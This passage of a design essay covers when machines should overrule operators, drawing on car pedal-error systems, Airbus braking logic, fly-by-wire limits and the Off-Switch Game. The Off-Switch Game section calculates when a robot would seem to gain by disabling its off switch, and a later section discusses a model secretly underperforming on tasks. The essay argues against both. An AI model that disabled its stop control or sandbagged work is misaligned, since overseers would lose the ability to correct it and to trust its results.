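A designer can instead lengthen *t*(harm). With a limit of ten deletions a second, the same developer would have lost about 150 files in those 15 seconds. But legitimately deleting the 7,332 files in the old mirror would have taken 12 minutes. Delayed deletion gives people far more time with less trouble, because the files disappear from the folder immediately but stay recoverable for weeks.

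There is much less room to do this with robots. Suppose that an attendant already holding a stop button takes 1 second to notice a wrong routine and half a second to press, and that the robot takes 1.1 seconds to stop. The total of 2.6 seconds might be enough if the robot has to cross a stage before it reaches anyone, but it isn't enough to stop a kick at a child already within range. Slower movements lengthen *t*(harm), which is one more argument for a speed limit. An emergency stop is still worth having for a dance that goes on for minutes, because it can prevent the next blow.

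### When recovery can replace prevention

By the goal set out at the beginning, a design fails if serious harm follows unless somebody reaches a stop control in time. Recovery also depends on somebody acting, but that person may have a month to do it instead of a second. It is reasonable to rely on it when four conditions hold:

- The copy is somewhere the agent's permissions do not reach.
- Somebody will notice the damage before the copy expires.
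- The harm that occurs before the restoration is tolerable.
- The action has no effects outside the system.

Baude's notes met all four conditions. PocketOS seems to have failed the first. It is doubtful that it met the third, since car rental companies spent a weekend without their bookings. For a hospital, 30 hours without access to prescription records would be intolerable even with a perfect backup.

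The third condition is easy to underrate. Let *g* be the chance that a restoration works, *H* the harm if the data are gone for good, *h* the harm for each hour of outage, and *T* the hours needed to restore. If we count the outage only when the restoration works, the expected loss from one wrong deletion is

(1 − *g*)*H* + *ghT*.

Suppose permanent loss would cost $500,000, each hour of outage costs $1,000, and restorations work 99 times in 100. With a 30-hour outage, the expected loss is $5,000 + $29,700 = $34,700. Making the backups perfect would save less than $5,000 of that. Restoring in one hour would bring the total down to $5,990. (All of these figures are invented.)

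If the conditions hold, an agent can work freely in a folder with a protected version history, and asking for confirmation before every edit isn't worth the attention it takes. The barriers described earlier then belong before actions that reach outside that folder, such as sending an email, paying an invoice or changing the permissions on the backups themselves. A robot near people has no equivalent space where every action can be undone. It can retry a failed attempt to put a cup on a shelf, but *g* is zero when it might hit someone.

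Companies can check the first condition directly. An engineer logs in to a scratch copy of the system with the agent's credentials and tries to delete everything, including the backups, then restores the system from what is left and times the recovery.

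## When should a machine be allowed to overrule its operator?

When a wrong mode would cause irreversible harm before anyone could stop it, the only protection left is for the machine not to carry out the command. Interlocks already do this, such as the one that keeps a factory press from closing while its guard is open, and few people object to them. People disagree more when a machine blocks, weakens or replaces a command because it has inferred that the operator pressed the wrong thing or would regret the result. If the inference is wrong, the operator may lose control of the machine just when they need it.

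### Cars that hold back the accelerator

The best evidence for overruling comes from cars. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake can make the error worse by pressing harder to stop the car as it speeds up. Older drivers in Japan make this error eight times as often as other generations, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*.

Most systems compare the driver's pedal input with the car's surroundings. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, describes a Toyota device that owners can add to an existing car. It acts when the car is starting or moving at up to 10 km/h, an obstacle lies within about 3 m in the direction of travel, and the driver presses the accelerator beyond a set point. The device then cancels the accelerator signal, so the engine idles, and a lamp and buzzer warn the driver. It doesn't apply the brakes, so the driver still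 has to stop the car.

A wrong-pedal error is harder to recognise when there is no obstacle. Toyota's engineers studied accidents that investigators had attributed to the wrong pedal, particularly those in which the driver had pressed it fully, and compared them with data from the company's connected cars (Toyota, 2020). They then excluded cases in which a driver needed to accelerate hard, such as turning right (across oncoming traffic, in Japan) or pulling away from a stop. In new cars, the resulting function works only if the driver unlocks the doors with a special key. With the ordinary key, the car responds to the pedal as usual, so drivers choose in advance whether to accept the extra interference.

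Another device on the ministry's list avoids the inference. It prevents slips by combining both pedals into one, which brakes whenever the driver presses it and accelerates when the driver tilts their foot to the right. But the ministry warns that someone who has got used to it may press the accelerator of an ordinary car when they mean to brake, which would be a mode error.

UN Regulation No. 175 sets international requirements for systems that limit acceleration when a driver presses the accelerator by mistake. It took effect on 23 June 2025, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175*. In the main test, the car stands 1.0 m or 1.5 m from an obstacle and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 per cent more slowly than it would if the obstacle were absent.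 A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² covers 1.5 m in one second and hits the obstacle at about 11 km/h. Few drivers could recognise their error and move their foot in that time. A 30 per cent cut reduces the speed to 7.6 km/h and halves the energy of the impact.

An amended version has been in force since January 2026. According to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026), the amendment adds pedestrians to the obstacles covered, light trucks to the vehicles covered, and a test in which the car is already creeping forward. The system must also display a visual warning and show the driver when it is off.

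Japan will require systems that meet the original version of the requirements in new models of automatic passenger cars from 1 September 2028, and in imported ones a year later, according to MLIT. The amended requirements will apply to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032. South Korea plans a similar requirement from 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*.

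The negotiators knew it was unusual to let a system override the driver. When Japan proposed the rule in 2022, Germany's expert said such systems would need regulation because they could override the driver, and France's expert asked about false positives. OICA, the carmakers' international body, noted that regulators had so far not accepted this in simple systems such as automatic emergency braking, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022).

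Overruling the driver is easiest to justify in the situation the Regulation tests. A driver a metre from a wall almost never has a good reason to press the accelerator to the floor, and a needless intervention usually delays the driver by a few seconds. The driver can still brake and steer throughout.

### Do these cars crash less?

MLIT's *事後評価分析* (2025), an official evaluation of vehicle safety measures, gives the numbers of vehicles and pedal-error crashes from 2015 to 2024. The rates below follow from those totals.

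| Vehicle | Crashes per million vehicles a year, without the system | With the system as standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars | 31.9 | 13.8 | −57% |
| Very small passenger cars | 38.5 | 15.2 | −61% |
| Goods vehicles up to 3.5 tonnes | 23.1 | 17.9 | −23% |

The figure for goods vehicles is based on only 19 crashes among those that had the system, so it is weak evidence. The difference for passenger cars is large, but the ministry assumed that the two groups had similar drivers and covered similar distances. Cars with the system are newer and often have other safety equipment. If older drivers tend to keep older cars, the comparison also exaggerates the benefit.

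The total effect is still small. The ministry estimates that Japan had 159 fewer of these crashes in 2024, a reduction of about a tenth, than it would have had if the system had stayed as common as it was in 2020. It also estimates six fewer serious injuries, but no reduction in deaths. These figures leave out crashes that damaged only property. An expert panel that discussed the results considered this an important gap, according to MLIT's minutes.

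Toyota (2016) found a similar reduction in car parks, using insurance data. Among about 63,000 cars of three models, 26,000 of which had Toyota's obstacle-detecting system, pedal-error accidents were about 70 per cent less frequent in the cars with the system. Toyota sells the system, identified the errors from customers' own reports, and describes the difference only as significant with more than 90 per cent probability, a looser standard than the usual 95. But this survey and the ministry's evaluation have different weaknesses, and both suggest that the systems prevent more than half of the crashes they are designed for.

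Neither result measures the effect of Regulation No. 175. As of May 2026, nobody had certified a vehicle under it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026). The Regulation also requires too little to help some drivers. Transport Canada examined recorded data from 14 real pedal-error crashes and found none in which the current rule would have required the system to act, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Transport Canada ACPE Research Testing* (2026). A manufacturer may build a system that acts in more situations, but it would also interfere with more drivers who meant to accelerate.

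### An aircraft that delayed its own braking

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain. The crew had been warned of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and were flying faster than usual, with one wing slightly low. The right wheels touched down 770 m down the 2,800 m runway.

The pilots now needed reverse thrust and the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that press an aircraft onto its wheels. The software allowed reverse thrust only once the aircraft's weight had compressed both main landing gear legs. It allowed the spoilers under the same condition or if the wheels were spinning fast enough. On the wet surface, they weren't. The left wheels touched down 1,525 m along the runway, nine seconds after the right ones, and the wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end at about 72 knots and struck an embankment, and two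 of the 70 people on board died.

During those nine seconds the aircraft covered 755 m, more than a quarter of the runway, and the pilots could not override the software. They had also landed fast, far down the runway and with a tailwind. The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions and actions as the main cause and the design of the braking logic as an additional one.

Airbus had a good reason to block reverse thrust in flight. In May 1991, a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. A pilot's command for reverse thrust is essential on the ground but can be fatal in the air. A machine should normally accept a command towards a safe state without checking it. Braking looks like such a command, but here it is one only after landing.

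The software failed to recognize that the aircraft had landed. It could not measure this directly, so its designers relied on compressed legs and spinning wheels, and both signs proved unreliable in a banked landing on a flooded runway. Removing the check would have brought back the danger of reverse thrust in flight. Airbus instead reduced the weight that each leg had to carry before the software treated the aircraft as having landed.

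So the same kind of system can be sensible in a car and dangerous in an aircraft. A false stop in a car park usually leaves the driver waiting in front of a wall. At Warsaw, the system's error used up runway that the crew couldn't get back. Before letting a machine overrule an operator, a designer needs to know what happens if the machine is wrong and how much time the operator would have to respond.

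### Hard limits and limits a pilot can push through

Airbus and Boeing answered this question differently in their fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In normal operation, an A320's computers won't let the aircraft bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can overcome it with extra force.

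The argument for a hard limit is that a frightened pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once without stalling or breaking the aircraft. The argument for a soft limit is that designers can't foresee every emergency, and a damaged aircraft is better than a crashed one. Individual accidents give some support to both arguments.

| Accident | What happened | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006, Boeing 747, 1985 | The crew lost control, fell about 30,000 feet and pulled out at around 5 g, which damaged the aircraft. Everyone survived. | Letting pilots exceed a limit |
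| Qantas 72, Airbus A330, 2008 | False sensor data made the computers pitch the nose down twice. More than 100 people were injured. | Letting pilots overcome the computers |
| US Airways 1549, Airbus A320, 2009 | The captain ditched in the Hudson River at low speed, and could pull fully back without risking a stall. Everyone survived. | A hard limit |

These cases don't settle much about when a machine should overrule its operator. On China Airlines 006, a hard limit on bank might have prevented the loss of control, and the crew would then not have needed to pull 5 g to recover. On US Airways 1549, the software that prevented a stall also reduced the plane's response to the captain's final attempt to raise the nose.

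Accident rates don't show whether pilots should be able to override flight protections, either. In *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, Airbus reports that airliners with fly-by-wire protections have far fewer loss-of-control accidents than the previous generation. But it groups Boeing's 777 and 787, whose protections pilots can override, with Airbus's own aircraft, so the comparison only supports having protections of some kind.

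The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why a design shouldn't be judged by its maker's philosophy. A system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. The pilots could counter it with a switch on the control wheel, but it activated again. In principle they could override it completely by cutting power to the motor that moved the stabilizer. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and an override gives little protection if operators don't know what is opposing them. As on Qantas 72, the machine acted with great authority on false information, even though the two aircraft were built on opposite design philosophies.

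### The case for obedience, with numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) reduces the question to one robot and one person. The robot has an action in mind but is unsure of *U*, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, the bad actions stop and the good ones go ahead, so the expected value of waiting is

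E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do by itself. An uncertain robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working. A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing from waiting, and if the person sometimes makes mistakes, it may do better by preventing them from using the switch.

Suppose the robot believes that an action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of costing 20. By acting at once, it expects 9 − 2 = 7. If it waits for a person who never errs, it expects 9. If the person makes the wrong choice in a share *e* of cases, waiting is worth

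0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

Waiting is worth less than 7, the value of disabling the switch, when the person's error rate *e* exceeds about 18 per cent. At an error rate of 20 per cent, waiting is worth 6.8, so the robot calculates that it gains 0.2 by disabling the switch.

Suppose the robot's belief is wrong, and the action is good only half the time. Acting at once is then worth 5 − 10 = −5. Waiting for the person, who is right 80% of the time, is worth 0.5 × 10 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 20 × 0.2 = 2. The robot expected to gain 0.2 by not waiting, but it does worse by 7. A person who is often wrong can still be a valuable check on a machine that makes different errors.

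*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a series of orders from one person and uses them to infer that person's preferences. The paper shows that if the person isn't perfectly rational and the robot has the right model of them, it can always do better than a robot that follows each order literally. It does worse if its model omits something the person cares about or misjudges how often the person errs.

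A performing robot can illustrate both results. It has a gentle routine and a vigorous one, and its operator presses the wrong button once in ten shows. One version of the robot obeys every press. The other follows the majority of the last five presses, including the current one, and treats a press that differs from the majority as a mistake.

| | Obeys each press | Follows the majority of five |
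|---|---|---|
| Gentle is always right: correct routine | 90% | 99% |
| Gentle is right only for children, at a fifth of shows: correct routine | 90% | 79% |
| The same venue: vigorous routine at a children's show | 10% | 74% |

If the operator always wants the gentle routine, letting the robot disobey removes nine-tenths of the errors. But at a venue that mixes adult and children's shows in random order, the robot's model doesn't include who is in the audience, so the robot overrides most of the operator's correct commands at children's shows and becomes more than seven times as likely to perform the dangerous routine there.

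This is also why a distance sensor is a better basis for overruling than a theory of what the operator wants. The sensor can be wrong, as at Warsaw, but a designer can test it against a tape measure. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience. Erring towards obedience matters most when the operator commands a safe state, because wrongly refusing may injure somebody.

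### What AI developers tell their models

The companies that make language models now publish their own answers. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to follow the intent behind an instruction and not just its literal wording. Milli and colleagues take a similar view, treating an order as strong but imperfect evidence of a preference. On either view, a model has grounds to question "reset the database" when the database turns out to hold live customer data. In editions of the Model Spec from 2025, OpenAI also told models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking.

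Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should take special care with destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before one. On long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as asking a question while it continues other work or making its choices easy to reverse. It should preferably raise doubts before starting, just as a surgeon should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it must not use deception or sabotage to resist people with legitimate authority to stop or correct it.

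Both documents describe behaviour that a company hopes to produce through training, but neither blocks an action the way a locked database does. Even a model that follows its guidance perfectly can lack information it needs. For example, the text it receives may not show that a database is live.

Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude not to secretly hold back effort on its tasks. Suppose a researcher asks a model for help with an experiment that the model has ethical doubts about. The model's objection may be reasonable, but if it deliberately does poor work without telling anyone, the researcher can't answer the objection because they don't know about it.

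Hidden resistance has the same fault as Degani's cruise control, because the operator can't tell apart two states that need different responses. A model that tries and fails looks the same as one that is holding back, so a researcher who sees only poor results may conclude that a method doesn't work and drop it. If the model refuses openly, the researcher can explain the purpose, give the task to someone else or accept that the task was a bad idea. A robot that silently weakened its dance would create a similar problem, because an operator who thought the first press had failed might choose a more vigorous one.

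### Four rules for a doubtful command

A designer has four main rules to choose from, and can use different ones for different commands in the same machine.

| Rule | Errors it can prevent | How it fails | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once, then obey | Slips, if the operator reads the question | An operator with a false belief confirms it | Work that somebody can undo |
| Require a deliberate override | Slips, and mode errors if the override names the problem | Operators learn to override everything | Dangerous actions that are sometimes necessary |
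| Refuse outright | Any error that leads to the forbidden condition | The sensor is wrong, or the designer missed a legitimate need | Severe harm with no good reason to risk it |
| Never resist a stop | Harm from the machine's own misjudgement | Somebody stops the machine needlessly | Every machine with a genuine safe state |

Asking the operator to confirm once keeps the operator in charge. That is enough before an agent overwrites a file with a protected history, but it would be a poor rule for a robot about to kick with a child in range, because an operator who thinks the kick would be funny will say yes.

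Outright refusal protects against that operator too. It is justified when the forbidden condition is narrow and measurable and nobody has a legitimate reason to enter it. For example, a performing robot never needs to kick while somebody stands within reach of its leg, and an agent never needs to be able to delete the backups with its everyday password. If engineers occasionally need to delete them, they can use a separate account that the agent can't reach.

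A machine should obey a stop command even when it has good evidence that the operator is mistaken, because a fault that makes it misjudge the situation may also make it confident in that judgment. It can still tell the operator why it thinks the stop is a mistake. A landing aircraft or a surgical robot halfway through a cut may have no safe state it can enter immediately, so the designer has to define "stop" for these machines as the quickest route to a safe state.

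### Designing an override

An override should require an action that the original error wouldn't produce. Designers can easily get this wrong, as the pedal systems show. The driver can cancel the intervention by holding the accelerator down for five seconds on Toyota's add-on device, or eight on a similar one from Daihatsu. A driver who wants to accelerate can do this, but so can one who is pressing the pedal as hard as possible in the belief that it's the brake. A separate button would distinguish between them much better, although a driver in a real emergency would have to find it.

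Nobody knows how often this happens. A member of the Japanese expert panel asked how the ministry's evaluation handled crashes in which the driver had overridden the system. The ministry replied that it had worked from aggregate data and hadn't examined individual crashes.

Like a good confirmation prompt, the override should also show the operator which condition it bypasses. For example, the display could read, "A person is 1.4 m from the robot. Turn the key to dance at reduced speed."

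An override should also end by itself, so that it isn't left on from earlier use. One add-on device in the ministry's guide has a button that turns it off until the driver next presses and releases the accelerator. Likewise, an operator should be able to override a robot's distance check for only one routine, and the next show should start with the check active.

The most serious objection is that a machine may block the one action that would save someone. Suppose a car is stuck on a level crossing with the lowered barrier a metre in front of it and a train 20 seconds away. The driver needs to accelerate through the barrier, but the system detects an obstacle and a fully pressed pedal. If overriding the system takes five seconds, the driver can still escape. If it can't be overridden, they might not, and if the override needs a menu and a password, they would probably run out of time. The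 designer therefore has to work out how much time an operator would have in an emergency before deciding how many deliberate steps the override should require.

Some machines rarely face such an emergency. For example, it is hard to think of one that would require a restaurant robot to dance vigorously beside a diner. A designer who can't describe a plausible case has little reason to provide an override, and the manufacturer can add one later if someone finds such a case.

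People may also take less care when they expect the machine to catch their mistakes. The Japanese crash figures come from real drivers who had the chance to become careless. If drivers with the system did take less care over the pedals, the effect was too small to cancel the benefit, unless differences between the two groups of drivers hid a larger effect. The danger is greater when people move between machines. An operator who has learned that one robot won't kick near children may assume the same of a hired robot that has no such limit. A visible sign of whether the protection is active, like the one Regulation No. 175 requires, helps prevent this mistake.

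**Routine overrides.** Operators can learn to ignore a check even if it passes the cost test described earlier. In the restaurant dance example, one command in 1,000 was wrong, and the check caught 90 per cent of the wrong commands and blocked 5 per cent of the good ones. Among 100,000 commands, it would correctly block 90 and needlessly block 4,995. With about 55 false stops for every correct one, a sensible operator would soon use the override without looking around the room, and the check would lose most of its value.

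Disciplining the operator wouldn't change those numbers. For half of the interventions to be right, the check could block only about one good command in 1,100. The designer can get closer to that rate by having the machine intervene only when the evidence of error is strong. Regulation No. 175 does this by requiring action only within a short distance, at no more than 10 km/h and with the accelerator pressed hard. As a result, the rule doesn't cover Transport Canada's 14 crashes.

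A designer can ease this trade-off by using two limits. For the imaginary dancing robot, the danger zone extended 1.0 m from its starting point, and the robot had to begin stopping when a person came within 1.9 m. The robot could always refuse to dance while anyone is within 1.0 m. Between 1.0 m and 1.9 m, a trained attendant could use a key to permit a slower routine for a colleague who is part of the show. The owner can count the overrides each week. If attendants use the key at every performance, the show needs a different routine or a bigger stage.
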